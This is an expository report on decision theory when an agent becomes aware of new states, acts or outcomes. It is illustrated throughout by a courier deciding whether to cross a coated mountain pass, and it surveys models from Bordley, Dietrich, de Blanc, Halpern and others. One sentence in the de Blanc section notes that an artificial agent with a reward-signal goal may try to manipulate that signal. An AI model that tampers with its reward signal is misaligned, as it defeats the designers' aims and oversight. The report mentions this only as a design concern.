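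4. Label the unforeseen event with the set of all the events that match. If nothing matches even on the most important characteristic, the label is the empty set.

In Bordley's example, each event has three characteristics with values of 0 or 1. No foreseen event matches the unforeseen event (1, 0, 0) on all three characteristics or on the first two. The foreseen events (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) match it on the first, so the unforeseen event's label contains both.

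He then assumes that the utility of an act in the unforeseen event is the average of its utilities in the events on the label. He reasons that this would be the best estimate for an event picked at random from the label. An event with an empty label still gets the same utility under every act.

Suppose the characteristics are whether the courier can get across and whether the footing is firm. An open pass is (yes, yes), a pass blocked by rubble is (no, no), and a coated pass is (yes, no). Then *v* is 10 if getting across is more important, because the coated pass matches the open one, and 0 if footing is more important, because it matches the blocked one.

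Bordley measures the importance of a characteristic by how much utility can change when that characteristic varies and the others stay at a reference level. If the courier takes the open pass as her reference, measuring the importance of footing requires *v*, the utility she was trying to find, because *v* is how good it would be to cross an otherwise open pass with poor footing.

If she cannot rank the two characteristics, she might say that the coated pass resembles the open pass and the blocked pass equally. Then *v* is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. Crossing scores 8 − 4*q* and is better than the road when *q* is below 1/2. When *v* was −20, *q* had to be below 1/12.

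Bordley shows that an agent who averages in this way can go back to her old list of events, as long as she adjusts their probabilities. Let p(A) be the total probability of the events with label A, leaving out those with an empty label and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. A foreseen event has itself as its label. If |A| is the number of events on the label, the score of an act *d* is

Σ over A of p(A) × (1/|A|) × Σ over E in A of u(d in E).

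Collecting the terms for each foreseen event E gives

Σ over E of C(E) × u(d in E), where C(E) = Σ over all A containing E of p(A)/|A|.

Each label's probability is thus split equally among the events on it. In the courier's case, the label "open" has probability 0.8(1 − q), "blocked" has 0.2, and the label containing both has 0.8q. Half of that last amount goes to each event, so

C(open) = 0.8(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.8 − 0.4q

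C(blocked) = 0.2 + 0.4q.

Crossing scores 10 × (0.8 − 0.4q) = 8 − 4q, as before. The courier again has her two-column table from the morning, with new numbers at the top.

Bordley calls these numbers *normalised commonalities*. In the theory of belief that Glenn Shafer published in 1976, the commonality of an event is the sum of the full p(A) for every label A that contains it. The courier's commonalities would be 0.8 for "open" and 0.2 + 0.8*q* for "blocked", which add up to more than 1 unless *q* is 0. An observer who saw her choose by the normalised version might overestimate how likely she thinks a blocked pass is. Bordley suggests that this could partly explain why people choosing under uncertainty seem to adjust their probabilities.

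The average depends on how finely the agent has divided the old events. If the courier had listed "blocked by snow" and "blocked by rubble" separately and thought the coated pass equally similar to all three events, *v* would be 10/3 and she would cross only if *q* were at most 0.375. More seriously, an average of old utilities can never fall outside their range. The courier's old utilities run from 0 to 10, so this method cannot assign a broken leg −20, or any other value below that of a wasted climb.

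### Extending the old preferences

The courier could instead keep her old utilities and form a fresh preference about the new outcome. Under Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences, she ranks gambles over the old consequences the same way after the discovery as before, so her old and new utility functions can differ on those consequences only by a change of scale. She can therefore keep 10 for a quick delivery, 6 for a slow one and 0 for a wasted climb.

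The theorem puts no condition on the utility of the new consequence. Karni and Vierø mention Columbus, who presumably considered that he might be shipwrecked, turn back or reach India, but could not have considered finding a new continent. Under their axiom, he could value finding the continent above reaching India or below being shipwrecked.

The courier can fill the gap by comparing outcomes with gambles, the method that gave her 6 for the road. If a coated crossing is worse than a wasted climb, she has to put it inside the gamble. She looks for the chance *p* at which she would be indifferent between a certain wasted climb and a gamble that brings a quick delivery with probability *p* and a coated crossing otherwise. Then

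10p + (1 − p)v = 0.

A *v* of −20 corresponds to a *p* of 2/3, so she can check this value by asking whether she would accept that gamble instead of a wasted climb. She may find it easier to value the possible outcomes of a coated crossing separately. If one in five such crossings ends in a fall with utility −120 and the others have utility 5, then *v* is 0.2 × (−120) + 0.8 × 5 = −20. Unlike Bordley's average, this method puts no lower limit on *v*, but it relies on preferences that she may have to form on the spot.

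Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, relaxes Karni and Vierø's assumption that consequences are fully specific, and allows the agent's descriptions of outcomes to change along with her descriptions of states. He imagines an observer who can list every fully specific outcome. The agent's own outcomes are sets of these, and they can be coarse or leave some possibilities out. Dietrich states six axioms modelled on Savage's and proves that they hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules:

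- The utilities of outcomes that appear in both the old and the new description change only by a change of scale.
- The probabilities of events that appear in both descriptions change in proportion, much as in reverse Bayesianism.
- There are enough events whose probability does not depend on how the agent describes the world. Sequences of coin tosses are an example.

The third rule lets Dietrich do without the lotteries that Karni and Vierø build into their framework.

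How much the first rule determines depends on what the courier meant by "quick delivery". If she meant a crossing on clean rock, that outcome is still on her list, along with the slow delivery and the wasted climb. The rule then keeps all three utilities in their old proportions and does not determine *v*, as in Karni and Vierø's theorem.

If "quick delivery" covered any successful crossing, the discovery splits it into two outcomes, a clean crossing and a coated one. Only the slow delivery and the wasted climb remain from the original outcomes. A change of scale can always restore the old utilities of two outcomes if their order is the same, so the rule requires only that the slow delivery is still better than the wasted climb. The courier can set these at 6 and 0 again, but the rule does not constrain the utilities of the two new outcomes.

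Dietrich also shows that an agent may be unable to keep one utility scale through several changes of awareness. Suppose she adjusts her second scale to agree with the first on the outcomes they share, and her third to agree with the second in the same way. The third can still disagree with the first on the outcomes those two share. This problem does not arise for Karni and Vierø, because their agent only adds consequences to a fixed scale.

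### Two readings of the old 10

Dietrich discusses two ways a coarse outcome can get its utility. One is to use the utility of a representative case. For instance, an agent who ignores decimals might value every number from 7 up to 8 as if it were 7. The other is to average the utilities of the finer outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility of being "rich" would then be the weighted average of the utilities of being very rich and moderately rich.

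Let *w* be the utility of a clean crossing. If the courier's old 10 was an average, and *q* is the right weight for the coated case, then

(1 − q)w + qv = 10.

Crossing now scores 0.8 × [(1 − q)w + qv] = 8, whatever *q* and *v* are. The old figure already allowed for coated crossings, so splitting it cannot change its total. If the 10 was the value of a clean crossing, *w* is 10, no equation links it to *v*, and a bad *v* lowers the score. With a *q* of 0.1 and a *v* of −20, the courier chooses differently under the two readings:

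| What the old 10 was | Clean crossing | Coated crossing | Score for crossing | Long road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average over clean and coated crossings | 13.3 | −20 | 8 | 6 | Cross |
| The value of a clean crossing | 10 | −20 | 5.6 | 6 | Road |

She can find out which reading fits her by considering another gamble, one that ends in either a clean crossing or a wasted climb. If *w* is 10, she should be indifferent between this gamble and the road when the chance of a clean crossing is 0.6. If *w* is 13.3, she should be indifferent when the chance is 0.45.

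The first reading comes close to Savage's ideal, in which the agent's preferences already reflect whatever the model leaves out. Dietrich treats it as a benchmark and doubts that it is realistic, since an agent who can weigh the finer outcomes should also be able to list them. He suggests that it might suit an agent who could have listed them but kept to a coarse description for simplicity. It could also suit a courier who based her 10 on a hundred earlier crossings, including some on coated rock that she never noticed, but not a courier who only pictured a dry path.

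Even the experienced courier cannot rely on the average once she has seen the residue, because the average holds only if the share of crossings on coated rock stays the same. Suppose one in a hundred of her past crossings was on coated rock, and *v* is −20. For the average to be 10, *w* must be about 10.3. If the residue raises *q* from 0.01 to 0.1, crossing scores 0.72 × 10.3 + 0.08 × (−20), or about 5.8, and she should take the road.

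### Outcomes whose value cannot be known in advance

The gambles work only if the courier can tell how she ranks a coated crossing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot do this for some of life's largest decisions. Someone deciding whether to have a first child might imagine being a parent, compare that with life as it is, and choose whichever seems better. As *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* explains, Paul accepts that people are inclined to choose this way but thinks it irrational, because they cannot know what such an experience is like until they have had it. She adds that the experience can change people's preferences, so they may value it very differently afterwards from any way they could have valued it before.

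Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* that such decisions are best seen as cases where a person anticipates awareness growth. The prospective parent knows beforehand which option will bring it. The courier had no such warning, but she faces a similar difficulty if she has never walked on slippery rock above a drop.

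One response is to treat the unknown utility as another uncertain quantity. If the courier thinks *v* has a 0.7 chance of being 8 and a 0.3 chance of being −20, its expected value is −0.4, and she should cross only if *q* is below about 0.24. She needs a list of possible values and a probability for each, and people who have crossed the pass in this condition can give her some help. Reports from other parents are less useful to the prospective parent, whose preferences may change in a way that theirs did not.

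Another response is to rely on the values a person already knows. According to *Rational transformative decision-making*, several authors hold that what an experience is like is often irrelevant to ranking the options, because other considerations settle the ranking. If a fall would cost the courier a season's wages, that loss alone might put *v* below −15, and at a *q* of 0.1 she would then take the road without knowing how a coated crossing feels. Paul replies that the unknown part of the value can always be large enough to outweigh the known part. This worry is reasonable for parenthood but less troubling on the pass, where the experience of slippery rock would have to be worth a season's wages to change the courier's mind.

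### Refining values before acting

An agent can sometimes learn more about her values by thinking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first they see only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have the part they want.

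London and Mohseni model this as splitting an act into more specific acts. Suppose an act with utility U₀ splits into two versions, whose utilities u₁ and u₂ the agent does not yet know. Let *r* be the probability she will give to the first version, if she performs the act at all. They assume that

U₀ = the expected value of r·u₁ + (1 − r)·u₂,

so she does not expect reflection to make the act look better or worse on average. They also assume that she sees some chance that the two versions differ in utility. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them that gives both some weight. If the act was her best option, she can therefore expect to do better by refining it first and then choosing the better version.

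For example, suppose that before she sees the residue, the courier realises that she could cross by a ridge or by a gully. She thinks one route would score 9 and the other 7, but does not yet know which. The average is 8, her old score for crossing. If she works out which route is better, she can get 9, so she should do this if it uses up less than 1 unit of utility. London and Mohseni prove that if each refinement in a series uses up the same amount of utility and the gains shrink, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

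The courier cannot choose between a clean and a coated crossing in this way, because which one she gets depends on the rock. Working out *v* helps her only if it might change her route. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *v* is equally likely to be 8 or −20. Without knowing which, she takes the road, because it scores 6 and crossing scores 5.44. If she works out *v* first, she crosses when it is 8 and gets 7.68, and takes the road when it is −20 and gets 6. Her average is then 6.84, which is 0.84 more than the road alone, so working out *v* is worth up to 0.84 to her.

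The assumption about averages is also hard to apply to her. If her old 10 was the value of a clean crossing, noticing a hazard lowers the score for crossing, and she had not allowed for this in advance. An agent who expects to discover more hazards than benefits would have to lower the scores of her options beforehand, which means assigning some utility to consequences she has not yet discovered.

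London and Mohseni's other result for a single agent offers a way of choosing without *v*. Suppose the courier prefers the pass for speed and the road for safety, and cannot say how much danger a quick delivery is worth. She then splits "take the road" into walking and riding on the mail coach. If the coach is faster than the pass and as safe as walking, it is the best option on both counts, and she can choose it without weighing speed against safety. London and Mohseni prove only that refinement has some chance of revealing such an act, if the agent's beliefs allow for one.

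### Translating utilities into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that replace their whole model of the world. He imagines an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent moves from classical to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

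A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. The signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

His own method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If φ(t | s) is the weight that the translation gives to old state *t* for new state *s*, the new utility is

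U_new(s) = Σ over t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a translation in the opposite direction, from old states to new ones. Together, the two translations should allow each model to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and also compares what the agent would observe under each model. He measures every mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total divergence.

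De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while the other positions have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points and found several solutions that no small change would improve. In the best one, the ends translate to the old ends, and the new middle position translates about equally to the two old inner positions. As hoped, the right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have received a utility of about 0.5.

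The courier could apply the same idea to the coated pass. If setting out on coated rock gets her across about half the time, its closest translation may be an even mixture of "open" and "blocked", which gives a *v* of 5, as Bordley's method did. This method shares a weakness with Bordley's, because every translated utility is an average of old ones and so must also lie between 0 and 10. The old model doesn't include a fall, and its closest outcome is failing to get across, so the translation would treat a broken leg as no worse than a wasted climb.

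De Blanc acknowledges other limits. He describes the method as ad hoc, and it covers only models with finitely many states and becomes impractical to compute for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so it could not handle the discovery of a new act. As a possible alternative, he suggests giving the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states and having it generalise to the rest. The courier would then have to extend a scale whose worst outcome is a wasted climb to include a fall, and her old utilities do not determine how much worse the fall should be.

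## Agents that discover new states while they act

So far the courier has had one parcel and one choice. If she made the trip every day, she could guess a value for the coated pass, try it, and replace the guess with the value she found. But the guess also affects whether she tries the pass. If she sets *v* at −20 and always takes the road, she will never learn that a coated crossing is worth 8.

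Computer scientists usually describe repeated choices like these as a *Markov decision process*. A state here is the agent's current situation, such as standing at the foot of the pass. At each step the agent chooses an act, which brings a reward and moves her to another state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the present state and the act. She looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing acts, that earns as much reward as possible over time. In the usual version she may have to learn the probabilities and rewards, but she knows all the states and acts from the start. Four models drop or weaken that assumption.

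### Searching for acts that are not on the list

In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014, originally 2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena consider an agent who knows that her lists of states and acts may be incomplete. They think new states cause little trouble, because an agent who reaches one and knows what she can do there can use standard methods. New acts are harder, since she cannot try something she has not thought of. They therefore give her a special act called *explore*, which leaves her in the same state but may bring a new act to mind. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, which takes time.

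Let D(j, t) be the chance that the *t*th search succeeds when *j* acts are left to find and all earlier searches have failed. For someone looking for the power button on a phone, this chance rises with each failure because there is less surface left to check. For a mathematician looking for a proof, it may fall as she starts to doubt that a proof exists. If she tests possibilities at random, it stays the same.

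Suppose there is a safer path across the pass, and the courier knows that it exists and what it is worth, but not where it is. Her chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first search, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and in general 1/(t + 1)². The chance that she still has not found it after *t* searches is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that she has found nothing is 3/4 after one search and 5/8 after three, and it never falls to 1/2, so she is more likely to miss the path than to find it however long she looks. If her chances on successive searches were instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of having found nothing after *t* searches would be 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero.

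The two cases differ because the chances in the first series add up to a finite total and those in the second do not. Halpern and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the sum of D(1, t) over all *t* is finite, no single search is certain to succeed, and a missing act could improve on the known ones, then no algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best reward in every process that fits what the agent knows. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX can. How fast it learns depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of searches, URMAX can learn in polynomial time, but if it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time. When a computer tests a finite list of helicopter manoeuvres at random, the chance of success is constant, so the sum grows quickly and learning is feasible.

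URMAX extends RMAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. An RMAX agent assumes that any act it has not tried often enough in a given state leads to a fictitious state that pays the maximum reward forever, so it seeks out unfamiliar acts. Once it has tried an act often enough, it replaces this assumption with the frequencies it has observed. URMAX treats newly discovered acts and states the same way, at first valuing them as if they led to the maximum reward.

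The agent also has to decide when to stop searching. In each state, URMAX repeats *explore* until the sum of the values of D(1, t) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the chance of failure the agent will tolerate. If D(1, t) is always 0.1, N is 10 and δ is 0.05, that takes 67 searches in each state. The agent does not need to know the number of states, the number of acts or the largest reward, because it starts with guesses and keeps raising them.

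The guarantee offers little protection to an agent that can be permanently harmed. Halpern and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. If a fall ends the courier's career, the worst starting state is lying injured below the ledge, where every policy earns zero reward. The benchmark is therefore zero, and URMAX meets it even if it causes her to fall on the first morning.

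### Learning from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) added a second source of discoveries. In its main example, a farmer has grown barley for several seasons and thinks she knows the best grain and fertiliser. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour tells her that it is infected with a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that she should use fungicide. Until then, the farmer had no concept of the fungus and did not know that she could apply fungicide.

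Innes and colleagues built an agent that could learn of new acts and variables while making one-step decisions that recur with fresh conditions each time. Its model was a *decision network*, which consists of a diagram with arrows showing which variables influence which, their probabilities, and a reward function. An expert sometimes told the agent that a different act would have been better, and that act could be one missing from the agent's model. The agent could also detect gaps itself. If two trials matched on every variable in its model but brought different rewards, a variable had to be missing, so the agent asked the expert what else mattered. The expert knew the whole problem, always told the truth, and introduced at most one new term in each message.

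A new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so these discoveries are refinements in this report's terms. The agent first gave a low probability to each possible link between the new variable and an old one. It kept the relative likelihoods of its old causal hypotheses, much as in reverse Bayesianism. It could not find out what value the new variable had taken in earlier trials, so it discarded its records but kept the probabilities it had drawn from them, treating these as if they were based on 20 trials.

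By this method, a courier who had found the pass open on 400 of 500 mornings would still put the probability that it is open at 0.8 after discovering coatings, but new observations would change that probability more. If she then found the pass blocked five mornings in a row, the probability would drop to 16/25, or 0.64. With her full records, it would have fallen only to about 0.79.

The agent gave a reward of 0 to any outcome about which it had no evidence. If the expert had said that another act would have done better than one that earned *r*, the agent assigned *r* + 0.1 to an outcome of the recommended act. Rewards in the randomly generated problems ran from 0 to 50, so an unknown outcome started with the lowest reward in that range, although Innes and colleagues describe the 0 as defaulting to indifference. On the courier's old scale, 0 is the value of a wasted climb, and with a *v*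 of 0 she should cross only if *q* is below 1/4. If her scale had already included a fall at −120, a 0 would have been fairly optimistic.

The agent still explored despite this low starting value, because it chose at random in 30 per cent of trials. These random choices and the expert's advice led it to unfamiliar outcomes that its own estimates gave it no reason to seek.

For the main experiment, Innes and colleagues generated ten decision problems at random. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables: seven acts, seven conditions that held before the agent acted, and seven results. That made more than two million possible states. The agent started with one act variable and one result variable, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of trials and messages. They ran 100 simulations of each version of the agent on each problem and measured *policy error*, the average reward lost by using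 the agent's final policy instead of the best possible one.

| Version of the agent | Policy error, most successful problem | Policy error, least successful problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Starts with all 21 variables | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Does not carry over old probabilities | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never revises its list of variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |

The third row gives some support to carrying over old beliefs, at least in problems where the discovery provides no evidence against them. The agent that started with the full list ended with the best policy, but often took three to eight times as long to run.

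Revising the list improved the agent's policy much more than its reward. On the most successful problem, the standard agent earned 70,043 over the whole run and the agent that never revised its list earned 69,541, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Each message from the expert used up one of the agent's trials. When Innes and colleagues made the expert less patient, it sent up to 15 times as many messages. The agent improved sooner, but its total reward fell to 48,726.

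In another test, on the barley problem, the standard agent came close to the best policy, while the agent with a fixed list of states soon stopped improving. In one run, the standard agent never discovered weeds or insect infestation. It instead linked the prevalence of insects directly to the yield in its model, which worked well enough. An agent may therefore not need a complete list of states to act well.

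### Starting from the average

Where no expert is available, the agent has to choose a first value by itself. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that learns over T episodes. Each episode has H steps and starts from the same state. The acts are fixed, but the agent may arrive in a state that it did not know existed. It then adds the state to its list, permanently, and values it at the average of the known states:

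V(new state) = (sum of V over the known states) / (number of known states).

Zhu and colleagues regard this as the natural choice for an agent that knows nothing about the new state. If the courier averages her old outcomes of 10, 6 and 0, she gets a *v* of about 5.3 and should cross when *q* is below about 0.54. The result cannot fall below the worst value already on the list, as with Bordley's and de Blanc's methods.

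The average is only part of the agent's starting estimate. The agent also adds a bonus of H, the most it can earn in an episode, for any act it has not yet tried in a state. This gives it a strong incentive to try acts once it is in a new state, but it uses the average when it considers whether to return to that state from elsewhere. The agent first values every known state at H and lowers these values as it learns, so the average it assigns to a new state is close to H if it discovers the state early and much lower if it discovers it later.

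Zhu and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over all episodes compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. With S states and A acts, they prove that regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For large T, the bound grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

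The algorithm that they adapted has the same bound without the last term, which they need because their agent does not know the states in advance. They claim that their bound matches those of the best existing methods, which do know the states, but only when H is at most A/S, meaning that there are at least H times as many acts as states. In a problem with 100 states, 4 acts and episodes of 20 steps, the last term is about 22 times the first.

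The proof also relies on two strong assumptions. One is the *homeland condition*, under which it is very likely that no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. The algorithm works only if its estimates never fall below the true values, because an agent that undervalues a state may never return to it and learn its true value. The average known value is a high enough estimate for a new state only because of the homeland condition. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying the average by any number below 1 could break the guarantee. If every state is equally good, for example, the reduced average would be less than the new state's true value.

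The other assumption is that every act, in every state, has some minimum chance of leading to any other state. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and a δ of 0.05, this minimum is about 0.4 per cent. The agent will very probably come across any given state within the first 100 episodes, whatever it does. For the courier, taking the long road would sometimes leave her on the coated pass, so she could not avoid the discovery even if her first value for the pass was very low. Every episode also starts again from the same place, so she could lose no more than the rest of one trip to an accident.

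### Evidence that no current model explains

In the 2026 paper *Unintended Consequences*, the agent discovers that her picture of cause and effect is wrong. She assigns probabilities to *causal models*, each a set of equations that determine how some variables depend on others. In every period she sets some variables, observes the results and revises her beliefs. If she observes something that every model she considers possible rules out, she can't update by conditioning, because that would require dividing by zero.

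The paper gives her a *conditional probability system*, an idea that goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Karl Popper in the 1930s. Instead of one probability distribution, she has one for every non-empty set of causal models. Let μ_F be her distribution given that the true model is in the set F. The distributions must satisfy two conditions:

- μ_F(F) = 1, so she treats what she has learned as certain.
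- If F″ is part of F′, and F′ is part of F, then μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′).

If F′ has positive probability, the second condition is ordinary conditioning. If F′ has probability zero, both sides of the condition are zero for any μ_F′, so μ_F′ can contain beliefs that do not follow from the agent's current ones.

Suppose the courier is certain that rock is slippery only after rain, and then slips after a month of dry weather. She discards every model that makes this impossible. Two models remain, one in which oil seeps onto the rock and one in which algae grow on it, and she had given both probability zero. Her distribution for this pair might give oil 0.7 and algae 0.3. She then multiplies each probability by the chance of slipping under that model. If that chance is 0.2 on oil and 0.6 on algae, the products are 0.14 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum gives algae a probability of about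 0.56.

The paper interprets the 0.7 and 0.3 as an analyst's description of how the courier would react. She need not anticipate the reaction herself, and the numbers are not beliefs she could have consulted that morning. They are close to the dispositions that Mahtani thinks a theory of awareness growth must consider. The framework can represent any such disposition that meets the two conditions, but it does not help her decide which one would be reasonable.

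### The cobra bounty and the sunrise ritual

Two stories in the paper show how much can depend on which act the agent happens to choose. In the first, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes, but they also breed them to collect the money, and many escape. The paper measures the snake population on a scale from 0 to 2. In the governor's model, the population is 1 minus hunting, where hunting is 1 if there is a bounty and 0 otherwise. In the true model, breeding adds 2. The governor loses 2 units of utility for each unit of snakes and 1 for paying the bounty.

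| | Snakes he expects | Utility he expects | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

He introduces the bounty because −1 is better than −2. His model cannot explain the increase in snakes that follows, so he turns to the beliefs he holds for that case. The paper stipulates that these beliefs favour the true model, and he withdraws the bounty.

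In the second story, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. Their model assigns a value of 9 to performing the ritual and 0 to skipping it. Each time they perform it, the sun rises, as both their model and the true model predict, so nothing they see counts against their belief. Skipping the ritual once would correct them, but they are certain of the outcome and see nothing to gain by checking.

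The tribe is in a *steady state*, meaning that its act is best given its beliefs, and the results of the act leave those beliefs unchanged. The governor also reaches a steady state after he withdraws the bounty. He had been as certain of his model as the tribe was of its own, and he discovered his mistake only because it led him to the act that exposed it.

If nothing in the environment is random and the agent's system of beliefs covers the true model, her behaviour must eventually settle into a steady state, because there are finitely many models and every change of belief eliminates at least one. But that steady state may be like the tribe's.

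When payoffs are random, the agent may never settle on one act. Suppose two acts each pay 1 with probability 1/2, but she considers only two models. In one, the left-hand act pays with probability 3/4 and the right-hand act with probability 1/2; in the other, these probabilities are swapped. If she keeps choosing the left-hand act, it pays half the time, which is evidence that the right-hand one is better. She switches, finds that the right-hand act also pays half the time, and eventually switches back. This cycle continues forever. Every individual result is possible under both models, so she never has to abandon them.

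### A value for the unknown

In the extension of *Unintended Consequences* where the agent suspects that her beliefs are incomplete, as in Karni and Vierø's 2017 theory of awareness of unawareness, she has a reason to experiment. Let ξ(a) be her probability that act *a* will produce something she cannot explain, and let v\* be her guess at what such a discovery would be worth, including its effect on her future. The value of the act is then

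Val\*(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (ordinary expected value of *a*).

The ordinary value includes the immediate reward and the discounted value of later choices, at which she may again be surprised.

Suppose that before seeing the residue, the courier thinks there is a 0.1 chance of such a surprise on the pass and none on the road. If only today's trip matters, crossing is worth 0.1v\* + 0.9 × 8, and she should cross when v\* is above −12. The possibility of a surprise makes crossing more attractive if v\* is above 8 and less attractive if it is below.

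The tribe would need a very high v\*. Suppose they value each day at 0.9 times the day before it, so that performing the ritual for ever is worth 90. If they think that skipping it has a 0.1 chance of producing a surprise and performing it has none, skipping one day is worth

0.1v\* + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 90) = 0.1v\* + 72.9.

This exceeds 90 only if v\* is above 171, nearly twice the value of the life they know. The paper similarly concludes that novelty appeals to the agent mainly when her familiar options are poor.

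In the formula, v\* is the same for every act, and only the probability of a surprise varies. For the courier, a surprise on a narrow ledge is likely to be worse than one on a road, so Bordley's objection to giving all acts the same utility in unforeseen events applies here too.

### High and low first values

The models differ most in how they would treat the coated pass on the day the courier discovers it. The comparison below puts their first values on her old scale from 0 to 10 and treats the discovery as a refinement.

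| Model | First value of a coated crossing | When she crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | 10, the maximum | Whatever *q* is |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 5.3, the average | If *q* is below about 0.54 |
| Innes and colleagues | 0, without advice | If *q* is below 0.25, or by random choice |
| *Unintended Consequences* | Whatever her new causal model implies | Depends on that model |

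In the last model, v\* affects her choice only before the discovery. Afterwards, she uses the utility that her new causal model assigns to a coated crossing, which could make her more or less willing to cross.

A first value that is too high tends to correct itself, because it leads the agent to experience that shows it is wrong, but one that is too low can last indefinitely. Suppose *q* is 0.5 each day and a coated crossing is really worth 8. If the courier starts with a *v* of 0, crossing appears to score 4, so she takes the road. Crossing would actually score 7.2, so she loses 1.2 a day on average, and she can't learn this from anything that happens on the road. Unless she sometimes chooses at random or hears from someone who has crossed, she is in the same position as the tribe.

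This is a good argument for optimism when the agent can recover from its mistakes, as Zhu and colleagues' agent does at the start of every episode, but not when a coated crossing might kill her, because she could not then use what she learned. Some designers therefore make the agent pessimistic and let it defer to a mentor, so that it learns from the mentor's choices instead of from its own accidents.

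## Judging how likely another unforeseen event is

The formula in *Unintended Consequences* requires the probability that an act will bring a surprise, and the courier only supposed that this was 0.1 for the pass. She cannot list the possible surprises, so she cannot add up their chances. But she can count how often something new has happened to her before.

Suppose she has a log of 200 deliveries, with one entry for each.

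| Entry | Deliveries |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 150 |
| Flooded road | 20 |
| Rockfall | 14 |
| Snow | 10 |
| Six other kinds of interruption, once each | 6 |

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. For the courier's next delivery, the estimated chance of a new kind of interruption is 6/200, or 3 per cent.

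To see why this is reasonable, imagine taking one entry out of the log at random. Six of the 200 entries are each the only one of their kind, so the chance that the entry differs in kind from the other 199 is 6 in 200. If the next delivery is like a random entry from the log, its chance of being new should be about the same.

The estimate depends on how the courier sorts her entries. If two of the six kinds recorded once were "frost" and "frozen spray", and she decides that both are ice, then ice has occurred twice, only four kinds have occurred once, and the estimate falls to 2 per cent. If every kind had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but she could hardly be certain that nothing new would happen.

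### Schipper's rule for new kinds

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, asks what an agent can believe about things she has no names for. He labels each thing only by when it first appeared. For example, a courier making three deliveries might meet one thing on the first two and a different thing on the third, or one thing on the first and a different thing on the last two. She can bet on either pattern beforehand without knowing what the things will be.

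Schipper assumes that she maximises expected utility at every stage, and that her bets have four further properties:

- She values bets on two patterns equally if they contain groups of the same sizes. Both patterns above consist of a pair and a single, so she thinks them equally likely.
- She rules out no pattern in advance.
- Her valuation of a bet on a known kind depends only on how often that kind has occurred and on the number of observations.
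- Her valuation of a bet on a new kind depends only on how many kinds she has met and on the number of observations.

Let T be the number of observations, *k* the number of kinds met so far, and nⱼ the number of times that kind *j* has occurred. Schipper proves that the agent's bets have these properties exactly when her probabilities take the form

P(the next observation is of a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

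P(the next observation is of kind *j*) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ),

where α is at least 0 and below 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that she expected more novelty from the start. A higher α means that each new kind makes her expect more of them.

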